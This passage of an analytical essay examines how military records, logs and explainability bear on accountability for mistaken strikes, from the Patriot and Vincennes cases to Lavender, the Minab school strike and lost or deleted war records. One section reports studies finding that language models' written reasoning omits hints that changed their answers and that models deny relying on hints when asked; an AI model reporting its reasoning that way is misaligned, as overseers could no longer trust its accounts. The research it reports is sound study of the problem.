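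Two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 article by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that the mistake was reasonable if each had made it independently than if one had passed it to the others. An investigator would need the radar and communications data to tell which happened.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance across the campaign. It found that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", but it could still identify a mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The panel recommended giving operators more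 control. A safety inquiry can reach a useful conclusion like this without knowing exactly what happened in each incident, but a criminal court could not convict a particular operator on the same evidence.

### Three investigations of the same lorry

Suppose that the munition in the earlier example attacked after its software gave the lorry a score of 0.91 as a missile launcher, well above the minimum of 0.85 required for an attack. The conclusions investigators can draw depend on which records survive.

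| | Launch order and impact video | Settings and scores as well | Test results and commander's briefing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Launched under an order; may have entered a wrong setting | Used the ordered settings; little basis for a charge | Probably cleared, unless the operator also knew of a serious risk |
| Commander | Chose the area and time; knowledge unclear | Allowed attacks at 0.85; may not have known what that meant | Investigators can judge the decision against the known risk |
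| State | Its weapon killed a civilian; it cannot show how anything verified the target | Must justify relying on software that misclassified the lorry | Must show that its testing, briefing and precautions were adequate |
| Manufacturer | No conclusion | Its software made an error, which does not prove a defect | Depends on the specification and on which errors it disclosed |

With only the order and the video, investigators cannot tell a software error from a steering fault or a mistyped setting. They can examine whether the order was lawful, for instance by checking whether it sent the munition over a busy road. As with the drone that kept no log, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent, and the relatives would have a better chance with a claim against the state.

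The settings and scores narrow down the possible causes. The munition attacked the object its software had selected, and the operator had not lowered the threshold. This is strong evidence in the operator's favour, but it is of little use in judging the commander. Investigators need the test results to interpret a score of 0.91, because it does not necessarily mean there was a 91 percent chance that the vehicle was a launcher.

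Imagine that in tests the software gave 0.85 or more to 95 percent of launchers and 2 percent of civilian lorries. The commander's briefing estimated that the search area contained two launchers and 100 lorries. If the munition examined every vehicle once, the expected numbers above the threshold would be:

launchers: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

lorries: 100 × 0.02 = 2.0

A vehicle above the threshold would therefore be slightly more likely to be a lorry than a launcher. With only ten lorries in the area, the expected number of lorries above the threshold would fall to 0.2, and about 90 percent of the vehicles above it would be launchers. The weapon and the threshold are the same in both cases, but using the weapon is much harder to defend in heavy traffic.

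If the briefing contained both the error rate and the traffic estimate, the commander had the information to see the danger. A prosecutor could argue that launching was reckless, and a court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt might convict. If the briefing described the software only as "95 percent accurate", the commander has a much better defence, and investigators would turn to whoever left out the figure for lorries. If the tests never included lorries with long loads like this one, nobody may have known of the weakness, and investigators would ask whether the testers should have thought of it.

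The same documents matter most in deciding whether the manufacturer is responsible. A criminal case against its engineers would be difficult, because the Rome Statute requires a person who assists a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it. A civil claim is more plausible, but under the US Supreme Court's decision in Boyle v United Technologies (1988), a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers that it knew of and the government did not. An undisclosed test showing that the software confused lorries with launchers could defeat that defence.

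### Whether better records close the responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes serious harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that using such weapons would be unethical if nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused.

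One response is that most apparent gaps in responsibility are failures of evidence. Programmers, data labellers, testers and commanders all shape an attack, often years and continents apart, so investigators may give up before they find the decision that mattered. Bo and colleagues think that digital logs and audits could help trace conduct to particular people. The lorry example supports this. Investigators with only two records cannot tell what the commander knew, but with the full set they might find that the commander had read the error rate and launched anyway.

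The opposing view is that a complete record can prove that nobody had the required intent. In another version of the example, the testers followed a sensible plan, the briefing was accurate, and the commander chose a quiet area. The software then failed on a kind of load that no one had thought to test. More data would only make it clearer that everyone involved was innocent. The record may also show that five people were each slightly careless, but none careless enough to face a criminal charge.

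The *Vincennes* case suggests that recording alone does not produce accountability, and that accountability gaps are not unique to autonomous weapons. Investigators had excellent data and people had made every important decision, yet nobody was punished for the 290 deaths. Investigators did, however, use the tapes to identify an officer who had failed to read his console, and his superiors then argued over whether to censure him. They may find no such officer when software identifies the target.

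Records can therefore provide missing evidence, but they cannot resolve unsettled law. If a commander knowingly took a serious risk, that is a war crime only if the court accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt. Legislators could settle that question, or they could make states pay for serious harm without proof of fault, which the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed under the name "war torts". Compensation would help the driver's family, but it would not satisfy people who think someone should be blamed for a wrongful death.

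Good records also make later gaps in responsibility less likely. The first mistaken attack on a lorry with a long load may be an accident nobody could have foreseen. Once investigators have shared the cause within the force, the next commander has reason to know about it. If the force kept no log and so never learned the cause, it could keep calling the same error unforeseeable.

### Whether records discourage candour

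Soldiers may reasonably fear that prosecutors will use a detailed record against them. An officer who expects a lawyer to read every message may write less, raise doubts only in conversation, or avoid asking a question whose answer would be awkward later. Investigators could then learn less about what people thought, even with more documents to read.

The fear has some basis, since a prosecutor would want the test results and briefing in the lorry example. But records also clear people. In the Kunduz case, cockpit recordings helped protect the German colonel from prosecution, and the settings log would do the same for the munition's operator. A soldier who followed the rules has more to fear from an investigation that relies on the memories of frightened or resentful colleagues than from one that has good records.

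Secrecy can damage trust too. After the *Gettysburg* incident, one pilot's account of being shot down appeared on social media. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the aircrew, who had nearly died, were upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or answering for it. The Navy later said it had taken action against those involved, but it withheld their names and any punishments.

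Armed forces can protect witnesses' candour by investigating causes separately from blame. US military safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a second investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline or legal claims. In Machin v Zuckert (1963), a federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold statements witnesses gave in confidence after a bomber crash, but not its mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage.

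The separation is never perfect, because a commander who hears that the safety team has found a serious mistake knows where to look. It may also keep prosecutors from ever learning that a witness admitted ignoring a warning. Confidentiality is easiest to justify for explanations that people would otherwise keep to themselves, and much harder to justify for a munition's settings and scores, which the recorder saves whether or not anyone expects a trial.

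## What is missing when the machine's reasoning is not recorded

Investigators can use the settings and scores in the lorry example to learn what result the munition's software produced, but not how it got from an image of a lorry to a score of 0.91. People usually call this the "black box" problem, a phrase that covers four different gaps in the evidence. Investigators can do something different about each.

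### Four gaps

Often nobody saves the intermediate values an image classifier computes. If the force still has the image and the model version, engineers can recover these values by running the model on the image again. If the image was destroyed with the munition, investigators have only the score, the threshold and the software's test results. Saving the image is therefore more important than saving the intermediate values.

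Suppose a larger drone saves everything, bombs a bus that its software took for a troop carrier, and lands safely. Investigators can use the saved calculation to confirm that the computer worked properly and that the software did score the bus as a troop carrier. They can also run the model on pictures of other buses to see which ones it gets wrong. But they can't tell from the saved values which features of this bus produced the score.

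After the attack, an engineer might use a second program to explain the classifier's output. That program could highlight the roof rack in a picture of the bus, and a court might conclude that the roof rack caused the drone to attack. But the drone's computer never produced the highlighted picture, and the program that did can be wrong. Investigators can use the picture as a lead, for example by editing the roof rack out of the image and running the classifier again.

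Some systems write out their reasoning, but the text may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what produced the output. A language model at a headquarters might recommend striking a house as a command post and cite radio traffic and vehicle movements, when the recommendation actually depended on an old database label. Investigators can still check whether the radio traffic existed and establish what the officer read before approving the strike. What the officer read is central to judging the officer, even if the text is unfaithful.

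Each gap needs its own remedy. If a ministry responds to every complaint about opaque systems by buying more storage, it will fix only the failure to save data.

### Why activations are not reasons

A neural network is a long series of sums. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. The results are called activations, and they become the input to the next layer. Imagine a network whose final step uses only three activations, 2.1, 0.4 and 1.7, with weights of 0.9, −1.2 and 0.5. It calculates the launcher score like this:

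z = (0.9 × 2.1) − (1.2 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 1.7) = 2.26

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.26)) = 0.91

These two lines account for the score completely, but a judge would learn almost nothing from them. The judge would want to know whether the 2.1 corresponds to tubes on the back of the vehicle, the length of its shadow or the track it was driving on. Training, rather than the network's makers, determined what each activation responds to, and nobody labelled the results. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 activations at this point and about 25 million weights. Many activations also have no single meaning. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

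A court needs reasons that the other side can dispute. If a lieutenant testifies that a lorry looked like a launcher because it carried four tubes, the other side can produce a photograph showing two drainpipes, or a witness who says that local builders all carry pipes that way. An activation of 2.1 in a neural network cannot be disputed like this, because it is neither true nor false and does not connect a fact about the lorry to a legal rule.

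Courts accept technical evidence that judges cannot interpret themselves. An expert can explain a DNA profile to them because laboratories know how often the method fails. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, might one day let experts explain a network's activations in the same way. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a language model, but reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Until such tracing has an accepted error rate, an expert witness will struggle to tell a court how far to trust it.

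### What saliency maps show

Engineers most often explain an image classifier's output afterwards with a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The value for pixel i is |∂S/∂x(i)|, where S is the score and x(i) is the pixel's brightness. Related methods hide patches of the image and measure the effect on the score.

Such methods can expose a classifier that relies on irrelevant features. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues tested one on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its results to 27 students with some training in machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the classification, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow as a likely cause.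 A weapon's developers could find a similar fault before anyone used the weapon, such as software that recognises launchers partly by the sand around them.

The method works less well as evidence about one attack. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, so that it could no longer recognise anything. Some popular types of map hardly changed, because they had mostly been highlighting edges in the picture, which any viewer would find plausible. Other types, including the simple one defined above, changed as they should. An expert witness would therefore have to say which method produced the map and whether it passes this test.

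Even a reliable saliency map shows only which part of an image affected the software's output, not why. If the lorry's load is highlighted, the software may have responded to its length, its shape or a pattern on the tarpaulin. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for models that people can understand directly, published two maps of the same photograph. They looked nearly identical, although one was meant to explain why the picture might show a husky and the other why it might show a flute.

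Masking parts of the saved image during a replay gives better evidence. If covering the lorry's load cuts the score from 0.91 to 0.34, while covering the cab lowers it only to 0.88, the load evidently mattered. Engineers would still need to repeat the test with several kinds of covering, because a grey rectangle is unlike anything in the software's training data and could change the score for that reason alone.

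### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an officer can read these steps much more easily than a saliency map. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such steps accurately reflect how a model reaches its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases on average, and R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

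Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithfulness without planted hints, which are artificial. They gave models thousands of paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and the same question with the rivers swapped. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did this in 13 percent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 0.04 percent when it reasoned at length. The method detects only biases strong enough to produce contradictory answers, so these figures probably understate the problem.

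The evaluation group METR reported a more encouraging result in August 2025. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, it almost always wrote those steps down. Written reasoning is therefore more dependable when the model needs it to reach the answer. A planning model that combines six reports to estimate how many people are in a building will probably leave a useful record, but one that relies only on the word "military" in an old file may not record that it did so.

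Asking the model afterwards to explain its reasoning is a poor substitute for a record. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had done so. Its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but the researchers' tracing showed that one part of the network had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. In 2026 William Walden extended the experiment with hints and found that models' answers would flatly deny relying on a hint, even when the models had been told they could use it and had been asked about anything unusual in the question. An investigator who questions a targeting model after a strike may get a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the model produced its output.

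The percentages from the 2025 tests do not give an error rate for military software, because newer models have since replaced those tested and none of the questions concerned targets. The test designs are easier to apply to such software. Before buying a system, a force could give it a set of intelligence files twice, once with an outdated label and once without, and count how often its recommendation changed and how often its written reasoning mentioned the label.

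The percentages do not apply to an ordinary image classifier, which writes nothing, but the more general finding that a plausible explanation may not match the process it describes is still relevant. A manufacturer could attach a language model to a classifier so that operators see a caption such as "four tubes on an eight-wheeled chassis". If a separate model writes the caption from the image, the caption may describe the vehicle accurately without reflecting why the classifier gave it a high score. A single model that both interprets the image and writes the text is closer to the models in these experiments, but it would need its own tests.

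### When the file contains only an approval

With a decision-support system, a person makes the final decision, and the file may contain little more than that person's name and the time they clicked. The officer who made the decision may know only that the program recommended the target. Defence ministries still often treat human decision-making as the answer to the black box problem, because an officer can be questioned.

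People's reliance on such advice varies. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might behave differently. Still, an investigator cannot infer from an approval alone that the person checked anything.

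The best-known dispute over such approvals concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. The officers described Lavender as a machine-learning system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the early weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval". The officers said they did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen a person.

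The sources also said the army had approved the system's wider use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent correct. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. This estimate is rough because the sample may not have represented the whole list and the army may have changed the rating that put a person on it.

The army rejected much of this account. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

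The two accounts are partly compatible. A program can cross-reference sources and still produce a ranking, and an army can require independent checks that analysts under pressure reduce to 20 seconds. The flat denial of prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence described how his unit used machine learning to find members of armed groups, starting from known members. But the lecture was about an earlier operation and does not establish how the army used Lavender in this war.

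Ordinary logs could settle most of the dispute without anyone interpreting the model. An investigator would want each person's rating, the threshold in force that day, how long the analyst had the file open and whether the analyst looked at the original intelligence. The public has seen none of these records. If they showed thousands of approvals, each made in under half a minute with no other file opened, the army's written rules would be weak evidence of what analysts did in practice. If they showed long reviews and many rejections, the six officers' experience might have been unusual.

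### The school in Minab

Much more has emerged about the strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, but most of it comes from unnamed officials, and even basic facts remain unsettled. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security analysis, three missiles struck the compound in quick succession. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) notes that nobody has produced a final casualty count.

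The error seems to have begun with how the school building was labelled. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had coded it as military when it passed the target to US Central Command, according to people The New York Times (2026) describes as briefed on the preliminary findings. By then, satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, and the old watchtowers were gone. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst's note was in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

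People had later chances to catch the mistake. Semafor reports that reviewers normally look at the target again in the last day or two before such a strike, and if anything seems odd they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders decided to bypass the database's warnings about old intelligence. A commander who dismisses a warning is in a much worse legal position than one who never saw it.

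Human Rights Watch argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. AP reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness".

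Someone could have aimed at the building without knowing that it was a school, and recklessness does not require that knowledge. Courts also disagree on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, as the previous section explained. The mission's standard, reasonable grounds to believe, is far lower than a criminal court's. Lawfare's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* says the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

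The Pentagon could test the mission's conclusion against its own files. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a review of all the relevant intelligence. An official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not release them before the midterm elections.

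No public finding shows that AI selected the school. Suspicion rests on the general use of AI in the campaign. The Pentagon used Maven throughout, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Central Command declined to tell journalists whether AI had played a part in this strike because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Semafor's sources, who include former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the base had probably been on a target list that the United States built up over decades, long before Maven could have proposed it.

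Both accounts could be true. Analysts could have given the building the wrong label years ago, and Maven could have moved it up the list on the first morning of the war. In that case the software would have passed on a human mistake, perhaps much faster than people would have. Investigators could check this from fairly simple records, without interpreting any model's activations. The records would need to show whether Maven ranked or displayed the target, which label and date appeared on the screen, and whether the warning appeared with them. If a language model had summarised the file, investigators would also need the summary, to see whether it left out the age of the intelligence.

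Semafor's article also argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. That is plausible, and the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to minimise risk, according to an article in Lawfare. But the databases already contained warnings, and the commanders reportedly went ahead anyway, so a better warning from AI would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

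### Whether the law requires an explanation

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duty to verify targets but does not require anyone to explain how each piece of equipment contributed. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether an army may rely on software that works well but that nobody can explain.

Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, two of the designers of the hypothetical targeting system discussed earlier, argued for transparency in 2021. They separate foreseeability, which is whether people can predict what a system will do, from explainability, whether they can work out afterwards why it did it. An opaque model can undermine both. Officials who review a new weapon must judge where its use would be unlawful, and commanders must take precautions against its likely mistakes, so both need foreseeability. After a bad strike, a state needs an explanation to decide who was at fault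 and prevent a repeat. Kwik and van Engers accept that the laws of war do not regulate opaque AI directly, but conclude that using a fully opaque system could still break the law by preventing people from meeting their other obligations.

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who studies military ethics, is more sceptical of explanations. He argued in 2024 that they mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system and are much less useful to the troops who operate it. He thinks training people to work well with a system matters more, and that an explanation may even make them trust it too much. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found some support for that worry in 2021, in experiments on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

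Armies already rely on things they cannot explain. A mine-clearance team trusts a dog that sits down when it smells explosives because the dog has passed tests in similar conditions, even though it cannot tell them what it smelled. Someone who thinks performance is enough would trust a classifier for the same reason, and would add that an army which picks a weaker but more readable model may kill more civilians. Kwik and van Engers took up this conflict between performance and explainability in a later chapter. Rudin argues that the two need not conflict, at least for data in tables, where simple models often do as well as opaque ones. Her argument is weaker for images, which most targeting classifiers have to process.

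A false alarm from a dog usually leads to an hour of careful digging, but one from an armed drone can kill a family. The comparison with the dog also fails when conditions change, because a test result is a poor guide to conditions that the testers left out. A commander who knows only the software's average accuracy will not know to keep it away from a builders' yard, where it may confuse long loads with missile tubes.

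The law is better read as requiring a reasonable decision by a person, not an explanation of each machine output. A score alone is often too little information for such a decision. Under Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, so an officer has to know enough about a score of 0.85 to tell whether it leaves real doubt. The officer also has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and no accuracy figure can substitute for that judgment. To make both judgments, the officer needs to know the system's error rates in similar conditions, the age of its data and its known weaknesses.

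An investigation after a strike requires more. In the Kunduz case, the European Court of Human Rights gave weight to the fact that the investigation had reliably established how the target was verified. A system's average accuracy cannot show how the target of a particular strike was verified. But a state could probably meet the standard by keeping the image, the model version and the settings, so that experts could repeat the classification and test variations of it. It would not have to keep readable reasons that the system never produced. The "decision logic" clause in Senator Kelly's bill might require more, but only if the Pentagon or a court read the phrase broadly.

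### The comparison with human judgement

Defenders of military AI often reply that human judgement is a black box too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. We accept a person's stated reasons without asking what their neurons were doing.

Those stated reasons can be wrong even when the person is sincere. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. An officer explaining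 a strike a week later may be doing something similar, as the crew of the *Vincennes* perhaps did.

Questioning a person is still more useful than questioning a language model. A witness can be confronted with a document, compared with colleagues who were in the room and punished for lying. This doesn't guarantee the truth, but it gives the witness reasons to be careful that a model does not have. A court can also judge whether a human reason makes sense, because judges and soldiers see roughly the same things in a photograph, whereas software may not. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that common image classifiers relied heavily on texture and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A reasonable person would not make that mistake, so a court would have no obvious basis for calling it reasonable.

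If one analyst confuses schools with barracks, the error affects the files that analyst handles, and a colleague may notice it. But a flaw in a classifier is present in every copy, possibly on hundreds of drones at once, which makes it more dangerous, though also easier to correct once someone has found the cause.

A machine's decision can be repeated, which is a large advantage for an investigator. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings about Minab cannot decide again without knowing what happened to the school. Engineers could rerun a targeting program's decision many times, with and without the warning, if someone had kept the file and the program.

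## How records are lost, deleted or withheld

A targeting program's decision can be rerun only if someone has kept both the file and the program. Armed forces have failed to keep much simpler records, even when clear rules or direct instructions required them to.

### Brigades that came home without records

The US Army requires its units to document what they do in war. Their field records cover fighting, casualties, prisoners, intelligence and battle damage, and a brigade of 4,000 soldiers can produce about 500 gigabytes of them a year. The army lost many of these records in the Gulf War of 1990–91, and then spent years and millions of dollars working out which troops might have been exposed to toxic smoke. In 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, new orders stressed the importance of keeping them.

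Orders to keep records often failed. ProPublica's *Lost to History*, a 2012 investigation with The Seattle Times, drew on army summaries showing that at least 15 brigades that served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008 and at least five sent to Afghanistan had no field records on hand. Another 62 units from Iraq and 10 from Afghanistan had too few records for an adequate history.

Some reports were probably never written. In other cases, units kept records on computers and then erased them because commanders feared that classified files would fall into the wrong hands. According to an army presentation, the headquarters over all army units in Iraq told those units in 2005 to wipe or destroy their hard drives before going home. A National Guard brigade received a similar order in 2009, a year after the army had issued new guidelines to protect records.

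An archivist who inspected the records in Baghdad said that the army and US Central Command each thought the other was responsible for after-action reports. The army had a central system for storing field records, but its top records manager said that units did not have to send him any.

Army historians had complained for years before the army sent them from base to base in 2007 to collect what records they could. ProPublica later requested a month of records from each of four units. Three found nothing and the fourth did not reply. The army secretary, John McHugh, wrote to two congressmen that some of the 1st Armored Division's records appeared "to have gone missing", according to Pacific Standard's *When War Records Go Missing*. He also wrote that attempts to collect the 82nd Airborne Division's records from Iraq had been largely unsuccessful, ProPublica reported.

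Veterans and bereaved families were the first to notice that records were missing. Christopher DeLara, who had served in Baghdad, spent five years seeking disability benefits before a judge accepted an officer's testimony in place of the missing reports. ProPublica's *A Son Lost in Iraq, but Where Is the Casualty Report?* describes a family still waiting for the army's report nine years after a soldier's death.

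Iraqi civilians may lose more in the long run. In 1999 Associated Press journalists used field records to help uncover the killing of civilians by US forces at No Gun Ri, South Korea, in 1950. Other reporters used the records to show that one supposed witness had not been there. If a unit in Iraq kept no records, nobody will be able to check allegations about it in this way.

### The Croatian artillery files

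In August 1995 the Croatian army shelled the town of Knin during an offensive against Serb forces. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later tried the commanding general, Ante Gotovina, partly over that shelling. Prosecutors wanted the artillery units' records, which should have listed the targets and the number of shells fired at each. They argued that military rules had required the units to create these records. Croatia also had a separate legal duty to give the tribunal evidence it requested.

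Croatia handed over some documents but said it could not find others, and it was unclear whether all of them had ever existed. In 2008 the judges ordered Croatia to search harder. In 2010 they declined to issue another order because they still could not establish what had happened to the missing documents.

Without a full set of target lists, the trial judges inferred the targets from where the shells had landed. They compared the known impact sites with places the Croatians could lawfully have attacked, and allowed 200 metres for error. They treated shells that landed further away as evidence that the gunners had aimed at civilian areas. They also relied on an order to put Knin and other towns under artillery fire. In April 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

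In November 2012 the appeal judges unanimously found that the trial judges had not justified the 200-metre limit. By three votes to two, they then found the remaining evidence too weak and acquitted Gotovina. Complete firing records could have helped either side. If a target list gave the coordinates of a barracks, a shell that hit the house next door would look like a miss, but a list that gave the coordinates of the house would have been very strong evidence of a crime. The judges had little reason to draw an adverse inference against Gotovina, because the state, not he, held the archive.

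Inferring intent from where a weapon hit would be even harder with an autonomous weapon. Shells scatter around the point where gunners aim, so an impact's distance from a lawful target is some evidence of intent. But a drone that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher may hit the lorry precisely, several kilometres from any real launcher, even though its commander wanted to hit only launchers. The impact point would not show whether the strike was a mistake or a deliberate attack on the lorry.

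### The video from Hawija

In the Dutch case, the defence ministry told investigators that the record did not exist, although it did. Dutch F-16s bombed the Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija in June 2015, and another Dutch F-16 filmed the damage the next morning. In 2020 the government set up an independent commission, led by Winnie Sorgdrager, to find out how the strike had killed civilians. In January 2021 the commission began asking for all footage of the strike.

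The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) lists the answers it received. In June 2021, officers at Volkel air base denied that the morning flight had taken place. That October, the ministry marked the images as present and classified in its list of documents. In November 2022, the ministry wrote that staff had judged the video not worth keeping and had overwritten it. The commission published its report in January 2025 without having seen the full video. Two months later, the newspaper de Volkskrant quoted a senior official who did not believe it had been destroyed. Three days later, the minister announced that staff had found the video at Leeuwarden air base.

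According to the report of a second independent inquiry, the Commissie-Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), an F-16 records video on a removable hard drive, and the next flight overwrites it. The unit's instructions were to save video "ONLY IF KINETIC", meaning only if the aircraft had used a weapon. In that case, pilots had to keep the footage from one minute before the strike to one minute after, along with any other significant events. The morning flight dropped no bombs, so the instructions did not cover its video. Someone saved 4 minutes and 25 seconds of it anyway, in the folder for the previous night's attack.

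Copies of the video were at Leeuwarden and Volkel throughout the commission's inquiry, including at the base where officers had denied that the flight took place, although anyone who knew the instructions could reasonably have assumed that the video was gone. The Leeuwarden squadron had no organised way of managing its archive until 2021. Staff had also put 26 seconds of the footage into a short compilation. The ministry showed it to successive ministers and gave it to the commission, but nobody recognised those seconds as part of the missing video.

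In November 2024, while the commission was still working, the whole video reached the ministry's central archive through a project to sort old mission records. Nobody told the commission, although it had asked that archive for the footage as well.

The Commissie-Brouwer found no deliberate withholding and blamed misunderstandings and poor organisation. Sorgdrager's commission still concluded that the ministry's conduct had unacceptably obstructed parliament's oversight. These conclusions are compatible because disorganised records can obstruct an inquiry as much as deliberate concealment can.

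It is harder to say how much the video would have changed. It showed that the explosions had flattened the industrial area and damaged nearby neighbourhoods. The Dutch commander in the region suspected civilian deaths and telephoned the ministry within hours to warn of them, but he left them out of his after-action report, which goes to the public prosecutor, because he had no visible proof. Sorgdrager's commission thought he should have reported his suspicion. A later inquiry into his conduct cleared him, finding that the video showed heavy damage but no sign of casualties.

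That inquiry also examined the after-action reports from the first Dutch deployment in the campaign. Only one of more than 500 mentioned suspected civilian casualties, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament. Commanders had consistently reported only what someone had observed, although prosecutors had told them to report suspicions too. This habit probably did more damage than the missing video, because the prosecutor uses the reports to decide which strikes to investigate. The reports were properly archived, but they were of little help because they left out the suspicions the prosecutor most needed to know about.

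Secrecy and reliance on an ally also limited access to footage. The best footage came from an American drone, and the ministry told the commission that the Netherlands did not have it. In April 2025 the minister agreed to show parliament one video of the attack with the operational data removed. He refused to show a wider view because it would reveal too much about how F-16s operate, according to the Ministerie van Defensie (2025).

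Even the commission had destroyed useful records. It deleted its interview transcripts four weeks after publishing its report, as it had promised its witnesses. When it reopened the case, it had to rely on its own thematic summary of the interviews.

### The special forces server

Between 2014 and 2019, Britain's Royal Military Police investigated allegations that British special forces had unlawfully killed people in Afghanistan. The investigators wanted to copy the main server at special forces headquarters and told staff there not to tamper with the data. According to the BBC, staff permanently deleted an unknown amount of data in 2016, before the police could copy the server. The headquarters already had general duties to look after public records, in addition to the police instruction about this server.

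The military police closed their investigation without bringing charges. A public inquiry under Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, announced in 2022, has examined both the deletion and the killings. Whatever the motive, the deletion damaged the investigation because the police did not know what the server had contained and could not rule out that it held evidence they needed. The police had left the only accessible copy with the organisation they were investigating. An instruction to preserve data works much better if investigators take a copy the same day.

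### Messages set to disappear

In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, created a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, in which senior officials discussed air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. He accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted the planned times of the strikes in the group. Waltz set some messages to delete automatically after one week and others after four.

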